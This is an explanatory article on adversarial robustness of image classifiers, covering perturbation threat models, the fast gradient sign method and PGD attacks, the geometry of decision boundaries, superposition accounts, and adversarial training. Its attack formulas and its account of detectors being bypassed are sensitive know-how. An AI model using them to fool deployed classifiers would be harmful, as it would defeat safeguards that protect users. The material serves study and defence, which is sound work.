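# Adversarial robustness as a defence against perturbation attacks: how it works and where it falls short

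## What adversarial perturbations are and how robustness is defined

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly. After someone adds a computed pattern to the pixels, the network gives a different answer, even though the two pictures can look identical to a person. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving the right answer under such perturbations. Image classifiers are the standard test case because an attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts, and the definitions below come from that setting.

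Attacks of this general type are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. Modern research began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that deep image classifiers fail in this way and coined the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. Battista Biggio's group independently developed a similar gradient-based attack the same year. Szegedy and colleagues also found that one altered image would often fool several networks, including ones with different architectures or training data. A year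 later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a cause and, based on it, an attack fast enough to run on every image in a dataset.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a probability p(c | x) for each class c. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. For a colour image, the numbers in x are the red, green and blue intensities at each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The classifier's parameters θ, or weights, determine the probabilities it assigns to each input.

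The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is close to zero when the model gives y nearly all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled examples.

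An attacker can run the same computation with the roles swapped. Keep the weights fixed, take the gradient with respect to the input instead, and the result gives, for every pixel value, the direction that makes the loss go up. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step in that direction:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

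The perturbation δ changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, up or down. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still easily read digits altered by that much.

### The threat model

"Small" needs a number, and "attacker" needs a description. A threat model supplies both: it states which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows of the model. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write the usual version as two conditions. For an input x with correct class c*, the attacker looks for a δ such that

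$$\arg\max_{c'} \, p(c' \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

The first condition requires a wrong answer. The attack is untargeted because any wrong answer is enough, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class. The second condition limits the size of the change, measured by the norm (written with double bars), to the perturbation budget ε.

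Most research measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The most common ℓ∞ budget for small images is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. A budget ε has to be stated with its norm, because the same perturbation can have a different size under each. If all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image move by 8/255, the change has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

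Norm budgets are popular because they are easy to compute with, and because a small enough budget more or less guarantees that the correct label has not changed. But they leave out much of what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. A crop can change pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a guarantee for that ℓ∞ budget would not cover it.

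The remaining part of the threat model is the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. Vassilev and colleagues assume that the white-box attacker also knows the training data and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of confidence scores or only the final label. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it transfers to the target. Grey-box settings lie in between, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but lacks the weights. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do, but defences should be judged in the white-box setting, because it tests the worst case and because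 a defence that works only while its details stay secret fails once they leak.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Because the threat model also allows leaving an input unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack causes the model to misclassify. If clean accuracy is 90% and an attack succeeds on 40% of the correctly classified inputs, accuracy under that attack is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

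Researchers can't measure robust accuracy by testing every allowed perturbation, because there are too many. In a 32 × 32 colour image with the 8/255 budget, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 options, even counting only whole steps of 1/255. That makes roughly 10^3,780 candidate images. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count an image as robust if all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

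A successful attack in such a test proves that the image is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that the image is robust, because a better search might have found a harmful perturbation. Suppose the attacks fail on 5,000 of 10,000 test images, for a measured robust accuracy of 50%, and a stronger attack later breaks 700 of those 5,000. The figure drops to 43%, and no future attack can raise it, because the broken images stay broken. Every robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value for that test set and threat model.

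The main test sets are two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. ImageNet has larger photographs and, in its common version, 1,000 classes. Networks often process ImageNet pictures at 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 150,528 numbers per image, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

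For a sense of the starting point, Salvatore and colleagues report both accuracies for a WideResNet-28-10, a standard convolutional network, with no defence. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.78%. Its robust accuracy, at 8/255 under ℓ∞, is 0%. (This is the one case where the upper bound must equal the true value.)

### Why small changes add up: a linear example

The arithmetic for a much simpler model helps explain how changes that are hard to see can cut accuracy from almost 95% to zero. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b to get a score s(x) = w · x + b. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. In this example, the input is a CIFAR-10 image, so there are 3,072 weights. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each. The budget is ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 under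 ℓ∞.

A perturbation δ shifts the score by w · δ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Every one of the 3,072 terms then pulls the same way, and the size of the shift is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.0314 \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96 .$$

An image that the classifier labelled "cat" with a score of 0.5 now scores about −0.46 and becomes a truck. (In practice the attack loses a little where a pixel is already fully black or fully white and cannot move any further.)

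If random noise of the same size replaces the attacker, each value still moves by 8/255, but in a random direction. Each term then contributes plus or minus 0.000314, and most of the contributions cancel. The variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of terms, so the typical shift grows only with the square root of that number, and here it is √3072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017. The classifier still labels the image a cat, with a score near 0.5.

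The ratio of the two shifts is √3072, or about 55. The budget and the size of the weights cancel, so when the weights are equal in size, the ratio depends only on the number of inputs. For an image of 150,528 values, it would be about 388. Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. In general, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the ℓ2 length of the weight vector, which comes to about 44 on a CIFAR-10 image for weights drawn from a bell curve. In the equal-weight example, the chance that random signs achieve even half of the worst-case shift is below one in 10^166, so testing a model with random noise reveals almost nothing about what an attacker could do to it.

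Goodfellow and colleagues stated this argument in general form. For n inputs with average weight size m, the shift is ε·m·n, which grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same. They also tested a linear model, a logistic regression trained to classify handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25. For a linear model like this, the fast gradient sign method is exact, so no allowed perturbation increases the loss more.

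It is less clear whether the linear example also explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, and because an attack derived from a linear approximation would not work so well if the approximation were poor. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. In the paper's tests they did not, and the path between them crossed significantly more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation. A looser version still seems possible, since the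 score can keep falling across many regions as long as the slopes roughly agree, and the fast gradient sign method does work. The linear example is most safely used as a proof that high dimension alone can make a model fragile.

### Evasion, poisoning and what counts as a defence

The attacks described so far change a model's inputs but not the model itself. Security researchers call them evasion attacks. Poisoning attacks corrupt the model during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the weights. NIST's taxonomy is the usual reference for this distinction. A draft of the next version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), dated 9 November, classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and is taking comments until 18 December.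 The finished edition (Vassilev et al., 2025) distinguishes the attacks by what the attacker must control, which is some of the training data for data poisoning and the inputs at deployment for evasion. Backdoor attacks require both, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern during training and later presents it to the deployed model. Robustness to perturbations addresses evasion, so a model with high robust accuracy may still have learned from poisoned data.

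Some defences against evasion leave the classifier and its weaknesses unchanged and add protection around it, such as a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, a step that cleans them up, or a check on the outputs. Robustness as a defence instead means changing the classifier itself, through its weights, architecture or training, so that its answer stays correct under every allowed perturbation. The main method is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs.

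Filters have often failed against attackers who know about them. A detector is often a learned model too, with its own gradient, so the attacker can search for a perturbation that fools the detector and the classifier together. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in this way, and that later work found detection to be as hard as building a defence. A robust model has no separate detector to evade, so the attacker must find a perturbation within the budget that changes the model's answer, and for some inputs none exists.

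## Why a more robust model leaves fewer usable perturbations

Making a model more robust can shrink the set of usable perturbations in three ways. Fewer inputs are vulnerable within the perturbation budget, the smallest harmful perturbation is larger for inputs that stay vulnerable, and fewer directions lead to an error at a given perturbation size. Robust accuracy measures only how many inputs are vulnerable at one budget, so two models with the same score can differ in the other two respects. In practice, all three tend to improve together because they depend on the distance between an input and the nearest error. Researchers still disagree about why that distance is so short in ordinary networks.

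### Distance, gradient size and direction

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's two highest-scoring classes tie. For a correctly classified image, the distance to the nearest point on this boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. An attack limited to perturbations of size ε or less can succeed only if that distance is at most ε. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose distance to the boundary exceeds ε.

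For a linear classifier with score s(x) and weights w, the distance has an exact formula in each norm:

$$\text{distance}_\infty = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}, \qquad \text{distance}_2 = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} .$$

In each fraction, the numerator is the margin and the denominator is the size of the gradient. The earlier "cat" image has a score of 0.5, and the classifier has 3,072 weights of ±0.01, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.5/30.72, or about 4.2/255. A budget of 8/255 is nearly twice what the attacker needs. A classifier that gave the image the same score with weights half as large would put the boundary at 8.3/255, slightly beyond that budget. Halving all the weights of the existing classifier would not move the boundary, because the score would halve too. Training has to find weights that shrink the gradient while preserving the margin. In a deep network, the formula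 is an approximation that works as long as the gradient stays roughly constant between the image and the boundary.

Penalizing large gradients is enough to give a model much of the robustness that adversarial training provides. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes an ImageNet classifier trained with a penalty on the summed absolute values of the loss gradient, the quantity that matters for ℓ∞ attacks. The classifier reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training. The gap widened at larger perturbation budgets but stayed below 10 percentage points.

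However, a small gradient at the image itself does not prove that the boundary is far away. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) found that networks trained long past their lowest test loss often had gradients close to zero at points away from the boundary, and many were exactly zero. A zero gradient gives an attack no direction to follow, whether the boundary is near or far.

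Distance also governs the number of harmful directions. Perturbations that differ only slightly should not count separately, so researchers count directions at right angles to each other. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the maximum for a linear approximation. If each direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, no more than 1/α² perpendicular directions exist, rounded down and capped at the number of inputs. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at ℓ2 distance ρ. A perturbation of length ε reaches it if the cosine is at least ρ/ε, so the number of harmful directions is

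$$k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{\epsilon}{\rho}\right)^2 \right\rfloor .$$

With ε = 0.5, a boundary at distance 0.1 allows 25 harmful directions. At distance 0.2 there are 6, and at 0.4 only one.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50. The table gives each network's accuracy when the attacker moves a given length in the direction of the shortest or tenth-shortest perturbation.

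| ℓ2 length | Ordinary training, nearest | Ordinary training, tenth | Adversarial training, nearest | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

At a perturbation length of 0.5, all ten directions break the ordinary network on every image. The adversarially trained network keeps 65.4% accuracy along the nearest direction and 87.2% from the fourth direction on, so it has fewer vulnerable images, larger distances to an error and fewer harmful directions. But at a length of 2, its accuracy along the nearest direction is under 3%, so adversarial training moved the errors farther from the images without removing them. Because the search found all 50 directions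 for every image in both networks, a count of directions is informative only at a stated length.

The 50 directions also imply that the boundary bends around the image. If each of the nine wrong classes met the correct class along a flat sheet, a search of this kind should run out after about nine directions, because the remaining directions would all be parallel to the sheets. Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary grows slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which contradicts the early idea of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets.

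Perturbations still cause errors only in particular directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tested projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. When PGD could change only a few randomly chosen pixel values of an ImageNet picture, it had difficulty finding errors, even when it could change those values by a large amount.

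Direction counts are easy to get wrong. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a network trained on single-step attacks for which a gradient-based count found no harmful directions on about 80% of images. The network was still not robust, since a single-step attack with a budget of 16/256 gave an error rate of 26.6%, and adding a small random step at the start raised it to 64.8%. The gradients near each image were misleading, which is called gradient masking. Paiton and colleagues found a different fault in the counts in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Clipping pixel values to the valid range rotates the perturbations, and on 100 digit images no pair was still at right angles after clipping.

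### How much of input space a network assigns to a class

Distances measured from test images describe only the neighbourhood of those images. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole input space and asked how much of it a network confidently labels as, say, "cat". They call this region the perceptual manifold of the class:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where D is the number of input values. Their hypothesis is that adversarial examples exist because these regions extend in almost every direction. If the "cat" region nearly fills image space, every picture of a truck is close to some point in it.

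To sample the region, they started from an image of noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They moved the image a small step in the direction that increased the log-probability of "cat", clipped any values outside the allowed range, and repeated this until the network was more than 90% confident. They collected up to a million such images per class and estimated the dimension of the collection in two ways.

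The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary across directions. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

If ten directions share all the variance equally, the participation ratio is 10, and if all 3,072 do, it is 3,072. Directions with little variance add little to it, so a cloud with 100 directions, one of which has 100 times the variance of each of the others, has a ratio of about 3.9.

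The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates dimension from the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-closest and closest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ^−d. The second neighbour is typically 7% farther away than the first in 10 dimensions, but only 0.14% farther in 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the method gives only a lower bound for large regions.

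| Set of images | Input values | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| CIFAR-10, natural images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | 20 to 24 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated |
| ImageNet, natural images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not estimated |
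| CLIP, region for a text description | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Natural images for the same descriptions | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, both measures of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to lower them. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In one with 71.07%, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Samples from those three small regions are recognisable as the animals, whereas samples from nearly all the larger regions look like noise.

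Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far the sampler had to move to reach the region. The average squared distance from a random noise image was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter, and the networks ranked in much the same order.

The ImageNet experiments showed the same trend across nine classes and networks with at least 70% clean accuracy. Unlike those networks, CLIP matches images with text and was not trained on a fixed set of labels. Its region consists of all images whose similarity to a description is at least 0.6, whereas natural photographs typically reach only about 0.3. The region for a string of gibberish was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

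### Why dimension should affect distance

The link from dimension to distance rests on a simplified model. Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid that has a random centre in the D-dimensional cube of images, and they ask how far a random image is from it. The expected squared distance is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2 ,$$

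where R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The image and the centre are both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12 in every direction, and the squared difference between them averages 1/6. Each of the D − d directions therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term comes from the d directions that the ellipsoid occupies. Across those directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius adds to the distance.

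For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. The first term is 3,062/6, or about 510, for an ellipsoid with d = 10, and 12/6, or 2, for one with d = 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues report total squared distances of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The squared distance between two random images is 512, so a low-dimensional region is about as far from a random image as another random image is.

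The direction of the effect is convincing, but the numbers do not match how fragile real networks are. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7.1, roughly four times the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. In the undefended network of Paiton and colleagues, a perturbation of length 0.25 was enough to cause an error on almost every image.

The ellipsoid also differs from a real class region in its thickness. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so any image above 90% confidence has a small neighbourhood that is above 90% too. Every such region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, in robust and fragile networks alike, and the estimates measure how unevenly it spreads. The first term of the formula assumes no thickness in the missing directions, but a robust network needs some, because it has to give the correct answer throughout the 8/255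 box around each image.

### What the correlation leaves open

The evidence from real networks is correlational, because no experiment in the study lowered the dimension directly and then checked whether robustness improved. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension and increase robustness separately, or the dimension could fall because the boundary had moved away.

The sampling method makes this harder to settle. The sampler stops as soon as confidence passes 90%, and an undefended network will confidently call almost any noise image a cat after a tiny change, so the samples stay close to the noise images they started from. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the reported 3,060. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 130,800, which also matches the reported figure. The figure of 3,060 may therefore describe the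 starting noise more than the shape of the "cat" region. Dimension and distance are also not independent tests of the hypothesis, because a sampler that has to travel farther has more opportunity to compress the samples.

Some of the fall in dimension could also come from the confidence threshold. Undefended networks are often at least 95% confident on test images they classify correctly, while robust networks are typically 60–70% confident. A 90% threshold therefore includes typical photographs for an undefended network but excludes them for a robust one, so an entire class region is compared with only the extreme core of another. Salvatore and colleagues use 90% for all the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 80% for ImageNet, which is also above the usual confidence of robust networks. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would be fairer.

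*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used a different measure and suggests the opposite. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both this study and the 2026 paper. The 2022 study took random flat slices through image space and searched each one for an image that the network assigned to a chosen class with at least 50% probability. Two flat spaces inside a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if slices of dimension d* usually reach the class region, its effective dimension is about D − d*.

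For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure. Wider networks and larger training sets gave higher dimensions, and training on random labels gave lower ones. Networks that coped better with Gaussian noise and with 15 kinds of image corruption had *higher*-dimensional regions. (Averaging several networks was an exception, since it improved accuracy and lowered the dimension.)

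The two results may be compatible, because Fort and colleagues tested random noise and corruptions rather than attacks. A network can handle noise better by extending each class over more of the space, but to withstand an attacker it must also keep the wrong classes away from each image. Still, the 2022 findings rule out a general law that better networks have lower-dimensional class regions. The evidence better supports treating dimension as a sign of how far a network's errors lie from its inputs, and does not establish it as a cause.

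### Steep slopes and faint features

The main rival explanations attribute the problem to what networks compute rather than to the size of their class regions. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed local linearity, which allows thousands of tiny changes to add up. Salvatore and colleagues object that multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, although a single step would be optimal against a truly linear model. Another difficulty is that, in measurements by Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training made the decision boundary flatter, so the robust network was more linear in that respect. This suggests that the danger is steep slopes spread over many inputs rather than linearity itself, and the success of the gradient penalty on ImageNet fits this view well.

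Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable partly because of their training data. Natural images contain faint patterns, which they call non-robust features, that help to predict the class but that people do not notice. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

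In their best-known experiment, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They slightly perturbed a picture of a dog, for example, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". After doing this throughout the set, they trained a new network on it from scratch. The new network still classified ordinary, unperturbed test images far better than chance. It could not have learned the right labels from the visible objects, so it must have learned them from the perturbations. The "cat" perturbations evidently contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

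This is strong evidence that perturbations are not meaningless noise, but it does not show that non-robust features explain all adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues argue that they cannot, because robust networks shrink their entire class regions instead of just ignoring particular features. That objection seems weaker than it sounds, because if a network relied on thousands of faint patterns and training removed most of them, an image would need larger and more organised changes to reach 90% confidence, which would also shrink the region.

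### Features that share neurons

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them directions that overlap slightly. These features rarely interfere with each other in a natural image because few are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together.

Suppose a network has to decide which of four classes has the most evidence, but stores the evidence in only two dimensions. It places class 1 opposite class 3 and class 2 opposite class 4. The score for class 1 is then its own evidence minus that of class 3, and the score for class 2 is its own evidence minus that of class 4. An input with evidence (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) gets 0.5 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2, so the network correctly chooses class 1. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 by 0.08 and lowers that for class 4 by 0.08, the scores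 become 0.42 and 0.48. The network switches to class 2, even though the evidence for classes 1 and 2 is unchanged and class 1 still has the most.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks on a task of this type. For a switch from class j to class k, they derived the best perturbation as

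$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where W_e maps the input to the compressed layer and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. That match is weak evidence by itself, since the formula is simply the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients whether or not features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise cautions that an attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

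In the control experiment, the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, and the network learned perpendicular directions. None of 1,000 attempted attacks produced an adversarial example at any tested perturbation budget, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true answer.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100. Adversarial examples persisted even when the overlap was small. Superposition is therefore sufficient to make a network vulnerable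 but not necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues also conclude.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. The exception was a dip in vulnerability when features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their amount. Adversarial training reduced superposition, leaving fewer features per dimension.

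The evidence is less complete for real networks. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change or measure superposition in ResNet-18, an image classifier. As a proxy, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But robust networks might also just have simpler activity, which this proxy cannot distinguish from less superposition.

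Another measurement fits the superposition account. In *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), 12 principal components captured 95% of the variance in the last-layer features of an ordinary ResNet-18, but an adversarially trained one needed 143. With more dimensions in use, features have less need to overlap. (This is the dimension of the network's internal features, which rises with adversarial training, and not the dimension of the class region in image space, which fell in the 2026 study.)

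Superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation towards "cat" activates a combination of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from this combination. The result is therefore consistent with either faint patterns in the data or overlapping features in the network. Both may well be present, since a network that uses thousands of faint patterns has more features to fit into the same neurons.

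### What high-dimensional geometry proves

According to several theorems, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples under certain conditions, whatever its architecture or training. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions in which any set of reasonable size lies close to almost every point.

The cleanest case has inputs whose n values are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Suppose a classifier makes errors on a share μ of these inputs. Then the share of inputs that lie within ℓ2 distance t of an error is at least

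$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + t\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65. These distances do not depend on n, but the typical length of an input does, because it is about √n. For 3,072 values that length is about 55, so a change of about 4% is enough to reach an error from half the inputs. For 150,528 values the change is 0.6%.

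Robustness improves slowly with accuracy. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, roughly doubles the distance within which an attacker is guaranteed to find an error for half the inputs, from 2.33 to 4.75.

Other theorems use different distributions. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) covers points on high-dimensional spheres, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers a broad family of concentrated distributions. All of these results require the inputs to be spread out in the right way. They also require the classifier to make some errors on inputs from the same distribution, because they show that other inputs are close to those errors.

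People recognise objects reliably under perturbations that defeat networks, although some perturbed images mislead people too. This does not refute the theorems, which apply to all classifiers, including people. If people really have no errors close to most natural images, then at least one of the theorems' assumptions must fail for them. Their error rate on clear images may be extremely small, or natural images may not be spread out in the way the theorems require. Nearby errors may also exist that nobody has found, because researchers cannot compute gradients through a human brain.

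The assumption about spread looks especially doubtful for natural images because their dimension is low. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions. In a 20-dimensional bell-curve distribution, a typical input has a length of about 4.5, so the distance of 2.33 that brings half the inputs to an error is about half that length, which is not a small change. If natural images resemble this case more than the 3,072-dimensional one, the theorems leave room for a classifier far more robust than today's networks.

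## How to train a model to resist perturbations

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss on the training images themselves. Adversarial training lowers it on the most damaging allowed version of each image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. Researchers had trained on single-step perturbations since 2014, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work builds on. They wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

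$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is taken over the model's weights, which the trainer adjusts to make that loss small on average over the labelled examples (𝔼 denotes this average). If this average is close to zero, almost no training image has an allowed perturbation that changes the model's answer. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so the trainer has to compute new perturbations after every update.

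### One step of training

No known algorithm finds the exact inner maximum for a large network in reasonable time, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. One iteration on a small batch of images then runs as follows:

1. The attack adds a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to every input value.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
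3. It clips any total change above 8/255 back to 8/255, and any value outside the valid pixel range back into that range. This is the projection.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the trainer freezes the perturbations, computes the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

In symbols, with step size α and Π for the projection, each round of the attack is

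$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

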